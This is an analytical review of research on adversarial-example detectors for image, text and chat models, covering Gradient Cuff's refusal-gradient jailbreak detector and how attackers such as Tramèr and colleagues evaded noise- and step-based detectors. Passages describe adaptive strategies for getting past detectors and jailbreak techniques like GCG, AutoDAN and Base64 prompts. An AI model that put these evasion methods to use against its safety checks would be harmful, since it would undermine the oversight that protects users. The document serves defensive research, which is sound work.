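A threshold of 3 would catch all three attacks. The C&W attack stops just past the boundary, so adding noise changes the label. PGD keeps increasing the wrong label's score until it runs out of steps, so that label's lead is far larger than the lead in an ordinary image. Averaging over noise makes the label more resistant to noise, but the attack still increases the lead as much as it can. The images from Roth and colleagues' evasion attempt withstood noise better but were still overconfident.

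An attacker needs an image whose lead is about 10 and falls to about 9 under noise. Tramèr and colleagues got one by making the attacked image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class, instead of making the wrong label as probable as possible. With the same limit of 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that used more computation, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When they also averaged the matching goal over noisy copies of the image, the detector caught none of the attacked images, although it still flagged some ordinary ones.

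Both attacks averaged over noise in the same way, but 71.4% of images remained detectable in one experiment and none in the other because the attacks had different objectives. Tramèr and colleagues say the detector rests on a common misconception, that the peculiarities of images from standard attacks can reveal all adversarial images.

In logistic regression, more confident predictions are also more resistant to noise, but this isn't necessarily true in a deep network. This is why the detector worked as well as it did against fixed attacks. The attacker could still control both confidence and resistance to noise.

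Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently broke the detector with nearly the same idea. They computed the average logits of each class with and without noise, and built adversarial images that matched both. In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a different network, the detector caught at most 2.2% of the attacked images at a 5% false positive rate, whatever the strength of the noise. They also mapped the surroundings of these images and found no cone, and the images were almost as robust to noise as ordinary ones. The cone was therefore a feature of images from particular attacks, and a misclassified image need not have one.

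Hosseini and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide whether an image was adversarial from the same measurements, the logits with and without noise. The network could use any pattern in these numbers, including excess confidence. It did much better than the original test against an attack that averaged over noise, catching 93.5% of those images at one noise level, compared with 48.8% for the original test. But it caught no more than 1.6% of images from the matching attack.

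They then gave the defender a chance to respond:

| Detector | Caught, matching attack | Caught, attack aimed at this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on matching attacks | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained over 25 rounds of new attacks | 83.1% | 2.9% |

All four figures are at a 5% false positive rate. Retraining helped the detector against attacks it had already seen, but hardly at all against the next one. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it comes from one network without adversarial training. It does show that the original detector's failure was not due to poorly chosen thresholds.

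### Stable under noise, yet close to the boundary

An attacker can defeat a noise test by moving the image deeper into the wrong class's region. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a second test. Their noise test adds random noise to the image and measures how much the class probabilities change. Their step test attacks the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. They reasoned that an ordinary image is stable under random noise but close to a boundary that an attack can find quickly. The detector flags an image if the probabilities change too much or the attack takes too many steps.

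Passing one test seemed to make the other harder to pass. An image just past the boundary fails the noise test. One deep inside the wrong region passes it but fails the second test, because an attack needs many steps to move it out. Ordinary images withstand noise yet take few steps to move, a combination Yu and colleagues called "almost paradoxical". They suspected that even an attacker who knew about both tests would find it hard to imitate.

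Their experiments seemed to support this. They wrote an attack that tried to produce the wrong label while passing the noise test and two versions of the step test, one for a chosen label and one for any other label. On ImageNet, at one setting, the noise test alone caught only 6.6% of the resulting images, but the step test for a chosen label caught 72.4%. At the attack's most successful setting, the full detector still caught 49% at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26% at a rate of 10%. Those false positive rates are high, since Carlini and Wagner had recommended that researchers report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Still, feature squeezing caught almost nothing under the same conditions.

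The combination is less surprising given how rarely random noise moves an image far toward the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and an image lies 3σ from it, where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Noise will carry the image across only about once in 740 tries, even though a typical noisy copy at the usual ImageNet input size (150,528 coordinates) is about 388σ from the original. The calculation is the same on either side of the boundary, so an adversarial image 3σ past it would pass both tests as easily as an ordinary one.

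Tramèr and colleagues found images that passed both tests. They started with an adversarial image deep inside the wrong class's region and searched along the straight line back towards the original. Images near the boundary fail the noise test and images far from it fail the step test, but many of these lines had a stretch where images passed both. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images in either case. Both results stayed within the defenders' distortion limits, although the limit of a tenth of each pixel's range was generous enough that the changes were often visible.

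The conflict between the two tests came at least partly from the defenders' own attack. It combined four goals in one objective, which are hard to satisfy together, and such a search can fail even where a solution exists. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the step test used an unusual version of PGD that did not standardise the length of its steps. Each step instead depended on the size of the gradient, which can range from about 1 for an uncertain prediction to 0.00001 or less for a confident one. The number of steps was therefore a poor measure of distance to the boundary. They think the detector would probably have been more effective with standard steps, but they left open whether it would have withstood a similar attack.

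Yu and colleagues had warned that CIFAR-10 was a poor fit for their method. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network, and because CIFAR-10 images have fewer dimensions, they are relatively further from the boundary. They advised using the detector only where both of their assumptions hold. Their warning could excuse the result on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, where they believed the assumptions held.

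### The cost of moving away from the boundary

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, used the same kind of measurement but drew the opposite conclusion. Their detector also attacks the incoming image and counts the steps until the label changes, but it flags the image if the count is too low. They rely on the familiar argument that ordinary inputs lie far from the decision boundary, while adversarial inputs lie close to it because attacks stop just after crossing.

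They tested this by estimating the smallest change that would alter each image's label. The estimate averaged 0.39 for the first 100 test images in CIFAR-10 and 0.0005, about 770 times smaller, for adversarial versions made with the C&W attack. For versions made with FGSM it averaged 0.27, much closer to the figure for ordinary images, because this older attack takes a single step of fixed size and doesn't stop at the boundary between labels. On one CIFAR-10 network, their best single detector had an AUC of 0.998 for the C&W attack and 0.71 for FGSM. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker result to that network's low accuracy, which made ordinary images easy to attack as well. On a better network, the AUC for FGSM was 0.90.

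Some detectors flag images for being close to the boundary and others for being far from it, yet each caught most of the fixed attacks in its own tests. One explanation is that ordinary images occupy a middle range. Attacks that minimize the change to an image produce images closer to the boundary, and attacks that optimize for high confidence or stability under noise produce images further away. A detector could set a limit on each side, as Yu and colleagues did in effect by pairing a noise test with a step test, but an attacker can then aim for the range between the limits.

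Zhao and colleagues considered two ways to evade their detector. An attacker could add the number of steps to the attack's objective, but they regard this as infeasible because the count has no gradient and each evaluation requires running a whole attack. The 2020 attack on Yu and colleagues' step test faced the same obstacle and avoided it by searching along a line. An attacker could also raise κ to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues concede that such images could escape detection, but argue that raising κ requires a larger change to the image, which people or other detectors may notice.

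On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the average number of steps from 1.4 to 34 and the size of the change from 0.41 to 0.99. The images became much more stable, but the change was probably still invisible, since Carlini and Wagner couldn't see changes averaging 1.1 on the same dataset. The reply is stronger for MNIST, where the detector caught every adversarial image up to κ = 15 and about 97% at κ = 20, when the change was roughly twice as large as at κ = 0. Zhao and colleagues added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce ordinary images and reproduces heavily altered ones badly. The combination caught every adversarial image, but the attack only raised κ and didn't try to fool the autoencoder.

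The size of the change an attacker needs therefore depends on the images and the classifier. This measure of difficulty is also harder to apply to prompts. A larger change to a photograph eventually becomes visible, and the attack fails because the change was meant to go unnoticed. Someone who writes a jailbreak usually has no original text to stay close to, and can make the prompt as long or as strange as necessary.

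### Classifiers with adversarial training

Sensitivity detectors work best on classifiers that already resist attack. Zhao and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 evasion test on an adversarially trained network and limited the total change to 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10 and never at κ = 15 or above. With the detector, it succeeded at most 3% of the time at any κ. The detector caught images just past the boundary, and the network's robustness kept the attacker from pushing them much further within the limit. This fits the theorem that a sensitivity test exposes attacks of a given size when the classifier withstands changes half that size.

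The attack that broke Roth and colleagues' detector may not work on adversarially trained networks either. It requires a small change to an image that makes its logits closely match those of an ordinary image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which this proved difficult on adversarially trained networks, and they expect their attack would probably fail there. They left open how well the detector would work on a robust classifier and whether someone could design a better attack on the combination.

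The first of two reasons for caution is that adversarial training lowers accuracy. In Roth and colleagues' comparison, the large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.2% to 87.3%, and the network still mislabelled almost half of the images that PGD had attacked.

The 3% figure also comes from the defenders' own attack, which varied only one setting. Tramèr and colleagues tested a different defence that used adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. They thought its evaluation was good and at first expected it to survive. With a better attack objective, they reduced one version's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% and another's from 55% to 37%, both at a false positive rate of 5%. Ordinary adversarial training without a detector achieves more than 37%. The defence did not measure sensitivity, but these results suggest that adversarial training provides some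 protection and that defenders can still overestimate how much.

### The same premise in 2026

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses the instability of adversarial images to recover their original labels. Recovery matters because a self-driving car that rejects an altered stop sign must still stop. The method attacks the altered image again until its label changes, then takes the new label as the correct one. If the image lies just past the boundary with its original class, the smallest change that alters its label should restore the original one. The method treats every input as adversarial, so it needs a separate detector to decide which images to correct.

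Morimoto and colleagues describe three detectors that rely on a second attack, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, and say they are very good at telling adversarial images from ordinary ones. One of the other two assumes that the first attack found nearly the smallest possible change and that this change left the image near the boundary. Both assumptions are about the attacker's behavior, so an attacker who knows about the detector can deliberately violate them, as happened with the detectors from 2017 and 2019.

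Morimoto and colleagues identify two cases in which their method may work less well. Black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's gradients, may leave an image some distance from the boundary. Targeted attacks may push it into a class to which the network had given a very low probability, so that the nearest other class is not the original one. They tested up to seven attack programs on image and speech recognition and report consistent results, including for black-box and targeted attacks. Testing many programs shows whether a method depends on features of a particular one. An attacker who expected the second attack would instead try to place the image where the nearest other label is also wrong.

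## Experiments that vary how far an attack goes past the boundary

If sensitivity detectors work mainly because attack programs stop at the decision boundary, the detectors should do worse when the same programs continue past it. Researchers have tested this on text classifiers by changing only the rule for when an attack stops. Most of these classifiers are versions of BERT or RoBERTa, fairly small language models that researchers train further for one task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. An attacker changes words or letters to try to change the label while keeping the meaning.

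### Detectors tested on attacks that stop early

Zheng and colleagues measured sharpness in a text's embeddings. Let x₀ be the embeddings, y\* the label the classifier assigns, and ℓ the loss for that label. Sharpness is the largest value of

ℓ(x, y\*) − ℓ(x₀, y\*)

over all points x within distance ε of x₀. The formula uses the assigned label because a detector doesn't know the correct one. The exact maximum is out of reach in a deep network, so they approached it with several steps of PGD.

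After a fixed number of steps, this search gets closer to the maximum for some texts than for others, so the results are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore tracked the Frank–Wolfe gap, which uses the current slope to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the allowed distance. They shortened the steps as the gap shrank and stopped each search at the same gap. On one attack against film-review sentences, this raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.95.

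These are the AUCs for BERT on three collections of text:

| Texts | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextFooler-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.751 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| News items (AGNews) | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.728 |

All four attacks replace words. TextFooler finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and swaps in near-synonyms until the label changes. TextFooler-adj does the same under stricter rules about meaning and grammar, and the detector was much worse at catching it. Both versions stop when the label changes, so closeness to the boundary alone doesn't explain the difference. When set to catch 95% of TextFooler's texts, the detector also wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary news items and 30% of ordinary film-review sentences.

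Random edits also detect attacks well. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, reasoned that an attack's word replacements work in combination, so disturbing some of them should undo the attack. Their detector, RS&V, makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each with random synonyms (80% for full film reviews). It adds up the classifier's scores across the copies and flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from the label the classifier gave the original text. They report average F1 scores from 0.90 to 0.97 across nine combinations of classifier and dataset. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct.

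Wang and colleagues also let the attack programs query the classifier and detector together. On one small network that sorts news items, accuracy on attacked texts was 81% to 89% with RS&V and 35% to 44% without it. They suggest that the detector's randomness made it harder for the programs to find a good attack. The result doesn't rule out a good attack, because they ran the same five programs as before. Carlini and Wagner defeated dropout on images only after they searched for an image that many random versions of the network mislabelled.

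Neither team tested texts that lie well past the boundary. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the classifier labeled the original technology story correctly with 99% confidence, then put the altered version in the "World" category with 54% confidence. A text that close to the boundary is bound to look sharp. In the logistic example, with |w| = 4, a step of length 0.1 toward the boundary raises the loss by 0.20 if the classifier is 55% confident and by 0.005 if it is 99% confident. The first increase is forty times the second, even though the underlying function is equally steep at both points.

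### Continuing until the classifier is confident

In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) first examined which adversarial texts a leading detector, RDE, caught. RDE learns which internal representations are typical of each category and flags texts whose representations are unusual. It mostly caught texts for which the classifier's top two labels were nearly tied, and tended to miss those where the wrong label had a clear lead.

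They then changed the stopping rule. A regular attack ends when the label changes, but a "far-boundary" attack continues until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 for SNLI, a task in which the classifier judges how two sentences are logically related. They chose these thresholds so that the classifier's average confidence on attacked texts would roughly match its average confidence on ordinary texts. In a text about the Steelers, an American football team, replacing "rock" with "trembles" changed the label, and the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was 57%. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised it to 95%.

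The results for TextFooler on film-review sentences, with a false positive rate of 10% for F1, were:

| Detector | F1, regular | F1, far-boundary | AUC, regular | AUC, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.736 | 0.442 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| RDE | 0.728 | 0.450 | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| DIST | 0.734 | 0.263 | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| ADDMU | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.888 | 0.880 |

"Confidence alone" flags texts the classifier is unsure about. DIST compares a text's distances to the nearest training texts in each category, and ADDMU is Yin and colleagues' own detector.

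RDE's F1 fell by more than a third, while its AUC fell by only 0.05. With equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary texts, F1 equals 2t/(t + f + 1), where t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. At f = 10%, RDE's true positive rate fell from 63% to 32%, which accounts for the whole drop in F1. A service that can't tolerate more than 10% false alarms would therefore lose about half of its detections. The AUC fell less because many adversarial texts still scored higher than a typical ordinary text, even though they no longer passed the threshold, which was set so that only the top tenth of ordinary texts would pass it.

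Yin and colleagues are too harsh in describing an F1 below 0.5 as worse than random guessing, because a random guesser gets 0.5 by flagging half of all texts, ordinary ones included. At a 10% false positive rate, random flagging would give an F1 of 0.17, and RDE caught about three times as many adversarial texts as random flagging would. The decline varied between datasets. On news items attacked with TextFooler, RDE's F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.79, and on restaurant and business reviews attacked with BAE, another word-replacement program, it rose slightly.

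The decline of RDE and DIST casts doubt on the usual way of testing detectors, but it isn't direct evidence against sensitivity detectors, because neither method measures sensitivity. On the regular attacks, the classifier's confidence alone detected adversarial texts slightly better than either of these more elaborate methods. A high detection rate on such attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to anything specific to adversarial texts.

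Going further past the boundary had little downside for the attacker. Yin and colleagues paid people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the altered texts kept their original meaning. The average fell from 3.96 to 3.90 for film-review sentences and from 4.11 to 4.08 for the longer reviews. TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences hardly changed (95.1% versus 94.8%), though the attack needed about 14% more queries to the classifier. The success rate of an attack that misspells words fell more, from 36% to 27%. The extra edits may also have made the texts less natural in ways the raters missed, since a detector that looks for improbable wording improved from an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81 on TextFooler.

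### Instability in confident adversarial texts

ADDMU, the detector that held up best, measures two kinds of instability. For the first, it makes 100 copies of the text, masking each word with a probability between 10% and 40%, and records how far the original label's average probability falls below 1. For the second, it measures how much the label probabilities vary over ten runs with dropout left on. It converts each measurement into a p-value, the share of ordinary texts that score at least as high, and multiplies the two, treating a smaller product as more suspicious. For example, p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 give a product of 0.005.

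With BERT, the detector's AUC on far-boundary attacks stayed above 90% of its value on regular attacks in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. F1 stayed above 90% of its regular-attack value in only 11 combinations, and in three of those it rose by more than 2 points. The five exceptions were all four attacks on SNLI and one letter-based attack on film-review sentences, where F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.63.

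These results are the best evidence in this group that instability measures more than closeness to the boundary. When TextFooler was used to attack film-review sentences, ADDMU's AUC was higher than that of confidence alone by 0.008 on regular attacks and by 0.061 on far-boundary attacks. ADDMU's lead over confidence was larger on far-boundary attacks in all 16 combinations. Sensitivity can add information beyond confidence only if the classifier behaves differently around adversarial inputs, as it apparently did here. One plausible reason is that the wrong label depends on a few replaced words, so masking them can restore the right label however confident the classifier was.

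Confidence alone still partly separated the far-boundary texts from ordinary ones, however. Its AUC of 0.819 means the classifier was less confident about a random far-boundary text than about a random ordinary one 82% of the time. The two groups' average confidence matched, presumably because a few ordinary texts with very low confidence pulled the ordinary average down. Most ordinary texts were still further from the boundary than the attacks.

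Some of ADDMU's misses were also texts that should not have counted as adversarial. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel the attacked film-review sentences. For the BAE attack, people judged that the sentiment had changed in 60% of the texts that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one of these texts, the attack had turned "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen", so the classifier's negative label was correct.

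None of the attacks was designed to evade ADDMU, although the far-boundary attacks were harder to detect than usual. These were optimized only for high confidence in the wrong label on a single unaltered text, without checking whether the model would still give that label under masking or dropout. An adaptive attacker would average the wrong label's probability over masked copies and dropout runs, and keep editing the text until that average was high. Attacks of this kind worked against image detectors that use noise or dropout. They may be harder to carry out when every edit has to preserve the meaning of a short sentence, but someone writing a jailbreak has much more freedom over the wording.

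An attacker can also try to set off a detector without fooling the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) presents such an attack and tests it on four datasets, with three detectors protecting four classifiers. The classifiers remained at least as accurate as before, but the detectors raised false alarms about texts the classifiers had labeled correctly. Users may stop trusting a detector if such false alarms continue. Taking the classifier's confidence into account restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%.

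### Flat regions on the far side

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured sharpness at every step of ten-step PGD attacks on four kinds of image network, from the original image to well past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at around the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss for the correct label kept rising. They named the flat region the "uncanny valley" because an image there looks stable by this measure but has the wrong label. Networks with stronger adversarial training stayed sharp for 20 steps, but an attack with 50 steps and a larger distortion limit reached flat regions in those networks too.

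This seems to contradict the finding of Zheng and colleagues that adversarial texts lie in sharp places. However, Zheng and colleagues varied the input, and Walter and colleagues measured how the loss responds to changes in the weights of the network's final layer. For a single input, their "relative sharpness" is

κ = ‖w‖² × Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) × Σᵢ φᵢ²,

where w is the weights of that layer, ŷⱼ is the probability of class j, and the φᵢ are the numbers the layer receives as input. The middle factor is the same p(1 − p) that appears in the logistic example, added up over the classes. With two classes, it is 0.50 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% confident. So the fall to near zero mostly reflects growing confidence.

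The two kinds of flatness are related because the final layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so a small change in the inputs has the same effect as some small change in the weights. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, uses this to prove a limit on how much the loss can rise close to an image. The limit applies only under certain assumptions about the network, and the paper doesn't offer it as a tight practical guarantee. Flatness in the weights therefore makes an input more likely to withstand very small changes, but doesn't show whether it would withstand the larger changes that a detector might use.

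Given this difference, the findings are compatible. Attacks that stop early leave the input near the peak of sharpness, and attacks that continue can move it into a flatter region beyond. The follow-up found the same pattern again in images and describes the loss surface as "sharp at decision boundaries, flat in confident regions—regardless of correctness". It comes from the same researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. Neither team measured whether the input sharpness reported by Zheng and colleagues disappears for confident adversarial texts.

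Sharpness can vary greatly with confidence alone. In the follow-up, Walter and colleagues multiplied the final layer's weights by a constant, without retraining the network. This scales every class's score equally, so the confidence changes but the winning label doesn't. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along an attack's path until it shot up. Two networks that make identical decisions can therefore give very different sharpness readings, and a threshold set for one may be useless for the other.

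In the 2024 study, Walter and colleagues suggested that an image deep in the valley might be easier to detect because the region around it is unusually flat. A detector could look for that flatness, but the attacker could respond by stopping earlier. Yin and colleagues' far-boundary attacks already used this kind of stopping point, with thresholds based on the classifier's usual confidence.

Another measure of how unevenly a classifier responds to small changes seems to depend on the decision boundary. Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, calculated how much more strongly a layer of BERT amplifies changes in its most sensitive direction than in a weak one. In the last layer, this ratio averaged 38.5 for texts attacked with TextFooler and 20.2 for ordinary texts, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91. For two other attacks, the AUCs were 0.86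 and 0.85. In a version of BERT not trained on film reviews, the AUC for the same texts was close to 0.5. Sapenov and Sapenov attribute the higher ratios for attacked texts to the boundary that this training creates, which every successful attack must cross. They leave open whether an attack could cross it and still avoid a high ratio.

The comparison with the untrained version is less conclusive than it looks because the attacks were designed to fool the trained one. The early-layer results are also unsettled. The abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* reports that attacked texts had lower ratios in those layers, with AUCs up to 0.75, but the later presentation reports almost no signal in the first nine layers.

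There is less evidence on flat regions for language models. Walter and colleagues ran GCG for 100 rounds on 100 harmful requests against three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They measured relative sharpness with respect to a compliant opening, such as a sentence beginning "Sure, here is", averaged over the tokens. For Vicuna, sharpness rose and then slowly declined. The decline was weaker for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed comparatively sharp throughout. Some individual attacks on each model still reached flatter regions.

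Walter and colleagues conclude that uncanny valleys exist in language models and expect stronger attacks to reach them more often. They propose using sharpness to detect jailbreaks, because most of the adversarial prompts they tested remained in sharp regions. If their expectation is right, that detector would work best against weak attacks. The averages are also hard to interpret as measurements of successful jailbreaks, since a prompt can stay sharp because the model is still undecided. The link between the final layer and the rest of the network is also looser here, because all three models are transformers, and the follow-up's argument that the final layer determines the curvature of the whole network does not hold for transformers.

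## Gradient measurements in language models

Gradient Cuff applies the unstable-jailbreak theory directly to a chatbot's refusals. Before developing it, Hu and colleagues added noise to benign prompts and GCG prompts and plotted how the refusal rate changed. The rate changed more steeply around the GCG prompts, so they reasoned that a steep slope could reveal a jailbreak that the model had failed to refuse.

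### The two checks in Gradient Cuff

The detector works with the refusal loss, φ(x) = 1 − p(x), which is the probability that the model does not refuse prompt x. To estimate it, the detector collects N answers and searches each one for a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", "I apologize" or "I cannot". If R of the N answers contain such a phrase, the estimate is

f(x) = 1 − R/N.

The refusal check flags the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, meaning the model refused more than half the time. The remaining prompts go on to the gradient check.

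For the gradient check, the detector draws P random vectors u₁, …, u_P, each with as many coordinates as a token's embedding. For each vector it makes a noisy copy of the prompt by adding μuᵢ to the embedding of every token, where μ sets the strength of the noise. It then collects N answers to that copy. The estimated gradient is

g(x) = (1/P) Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ.

Each copy adds a vector along uᵢ to the sum, in proportion to the change in refusal rate from the original prompt. The gradient check flags the prompt if the estimated gradient norm, the length of g(x), exceeds a threshold t.

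The threshold t is set so that the two checks together stay within the limit on false positives. Suppose there are 1,000 benign prompts and the limit is 5%, which allows 50 flags. If the refusal check flags 10, the gradient check may flag 40 more, so t is the 41st-highest norm among the remaining 990 prompts.

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues used μ = 0.02 and N = P = 10. A prompt that passes the refusal check then requires 110 answers, ten for the original and ten for each of the ten copies. The detector took 4.6 seconds per prompt on Vicuna with the answers generated in batches, compared with 0.4 seconds for an answer without the detector.

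### Detection rates on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on Llama 2 7B and on Vicuna 7B, a version of Llama 2 further trained on 70,000 conversations shared by users. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and made adversarial versions with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Base64 encoding and translation into German, French, Swedish and Chinese, none of them rare languages. The benign prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used 100 of these for the test and the rest to set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most 5% of benign prompts.

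These are the shares of prompts that ended in a refusal, averaged over five runs:

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.988 | 0.892 |
| AutoDAN | 0.842 | 0.492 |
| PAIR | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| TAP | 0.950 | 0.570 |
| Base64 | 0.802 | 1.000 |
| Translation | 0.946 | 0.811 |
| Average of the six attacks | 0.883 | 0.743 |
| Benign | 0.022 | 0.034 |

Without the gradient check, the average refusal rate for adversarial prompts was 0.698 on Llama 2 and 0.296 on Vicuna, and the rates for benign prompts were 0.012 and 0.008. The check stopped about 61% of the adversarial prompts that would otherwise have been answered on Llama 2 and about 63% on Vicuna. It added only 1.0 and 2.6 refusals per 100 benign prompts, respectively. It separated these two groups of prompts well, whatever it measures.

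On Vicuna, GCG suffixes and Base64 text were easy to catch. Fluent rewrites were harder, which would be expected if a pretext survives small changes better than a tuned string of characters does. In another experiment with a slightly stricter limit on false positives (3.4% instead of 5%), the detection rate for AutoDAN fell from 0.492 to 0.240, while the rate for GCG fell only from 0.892 to 0.866. Many AutoDAN prompts must have been just above the original threshold.

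Hu and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to classify content as harmful based on its meaning. Its strengths were nearly the opposite of Gradient Cuff's. With Vicuna, it caught 83% of the AutoDAN prompts but only 49% of the Base64 ones. Its average was 77.3% with a false positive rate of 4.0%, about the same as Gradient Cuff's. Given these results, using both kinds of detector together might work better than using either alone.

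### Refusals that the model would have given anyway

The rates in the table overstate the detector's contribution, because Hu and colleagues count a prompt as detected if it fails either check or if the model refuses it after it passes both. Without a defence, Vicuna refused 23.3% of the adversarial prompts. Of the 76.7% it would have answered, Gradient Cuff stopped about two-thirds.

Some of those answers were harmless, too. The keyword search treats any answer without a stock phrase as a success for the attacker, even if it is confused or useless. Hu and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to judge whether each answer amounted to a jailbreak:

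| Attack success, judged by GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.162 | 0.464 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.028 | 0.130 |

The detector still cut successful attacks on Vicuna by about 72%, so its benefit does not depend on the keyword search. SmoothLLM, which alters a prompt's text instead of its embeddings, left an attack success rate of 0.235 on Vicuna and 0.019 on Llama 2, where it did slightly better than Gradient Cuff. Only 16% of the adversarial prompts worked on the undefended Llama 2 by GPT-4's standard, so the headline true positive rate of 0.883 for that model mostly describes prompts that were not working jailbreaks.

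Searching for keywords could distort the gradient check as well. A model that can't interpret a noisy prompt may well reply "I'm sorry, I don't understand", which the search records as a refusal. If noise makes Base64 text unreadable but leaves an ordinary question clear, the refusal rate will appear to jump only for the Base64 prompt. This might help explain the perfect score for Base64 on Vicuna. It might also explain a test on Qwen2 7B, where the share of Base64 prompts refused rose from 3% without a defence to 100% with Gradient Cuff. Hu and colleagues present that test as evidence that the method works outside the Llama family, but an undefended model may fail to refuse Base64 text because it hasn't decoded it.

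The benign prompts were also easy. Hu and colleagues removed every query that Chatbot Arena's operators had flagged as toxic, along with very short queries and those that were not instructions. Their examples include requests for Python code and a funny love poem. Few people would expect a model to come close to refusing these, so the test provides little evidence about borderline prompts.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) supplied part of the missing comparison in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. When they set Gradient Cuff's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary benign prompts, it flagged 12% of borderline ones. That increase is modest, but they used only borderline prompts that the model did not refuse, which excluded many of the prompts closest to the refusal boundary. A sensitivity detector should have the most trouble with those. Adding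 borderline prompts to the benign data the detector learns from reduced the 12% to 8%, but it also reduced the share of GCG attacks caught from 90% to 85%.

### What the "gradient norm" measures

The following calculation uses the paper's formulas and is not a result that Hu and colleagues report. Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to *Inside LLaMA 2* (2023), a technical guide to the model. A random vector with 4,096 standard normal coordinates has a length of about √4,096 = 64, and two such vectors are almost exactly at right angles. The lengths of the terms in g(x) therefore combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If Δᵢ is the change in the measured refusal rate for copy i, then

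|g(x)| ≈ 64/(Pμ) × √(Δ₁² + … + Δ₁₀²) = 320 × √(Δ₁² + … + Δ₁₀²).

If the model always answers the original and always refuses one of the ten copies, the norm is about 320. If it always refuses two copies, the norm is about 450, and if it always refuses all ten, the norm is about 1,012. That value is the maximum, apart from slight variation in the random vectors.

The published norms match this ceiling. For GCG prompts on Llama 2, the median and the upper quartile are both 1,013.24. The match also settles a question about the equation, which in the paper lacks the factor 1/P. Without that factor the ceiling would be about 10,120. (Freshly drawn vectors would shift the ceiling by about 1% from prompt to prompt, so two values that agree to the second decimal suggest that every prompt received the same ten noise vectors.)

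Even if the refusal probability changed at a perfectly steady rate, the estimated norm would typically be about 20 times the true gradient norm (roughly √(4,096/10)), because each of the ten random directions picks up only a small part of the slope and the formula multiplies that part by a long vector. A norm of 1,013 therefore does not mean that the refusal probability would rise by 1,013 per unit of distance. Hu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true gradient as N and P grow, but with P = 10 their guarantee allows an error more than 60 times the true gradient norm.

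In practice, Gradient Cuff's reading is about 1,012 times the root-mean-square change in the refusal rate across ten noisy copies of the prompt. It therefore tests whether refusal is unstable under perturbation, but it adds noise to the embeddings instead of editing the text. The detection threshold was 429 on Llama 2 and 131 on Vicuna, which correspond to typical changes of 0.42 and 0.13 in the refusal rate. On Vicuna, a prompt that the model answered all ten times would fail the check if two of its copies drew three refusals each.

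### Evidence of a pocket around GCG prompts

Those norms are better evidence for the theory of the unstable jailbreak than the detection rates are. If the model answers a prompt that lies close to a flat refusal boundary, random noise moves the prompt toward the boundary about half the time, so no more than about half of the noisy copies should be refused. If five of the ten copies flip completely from answer to refusal, the norm is about 716. The chance that all ten flip is less than one in a thousand.

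The median for GCG prompts on Llama 2 was at the ceiling, so at least half of the prompts that Hu and colleagues measured there reached it. A prompt that has passed the refusal check can reach the ceiling only if the model answered the original all ten times and refused in all hundred of its responses to the noisy copies. The median on Vicuna was 876, also well above 716. A flat boundary can't produce these numbers, however close the prompts are to it. These prompts seem to lie in something like the isolated pockets that researchers looked for around adversarial images and mostly failed to find.

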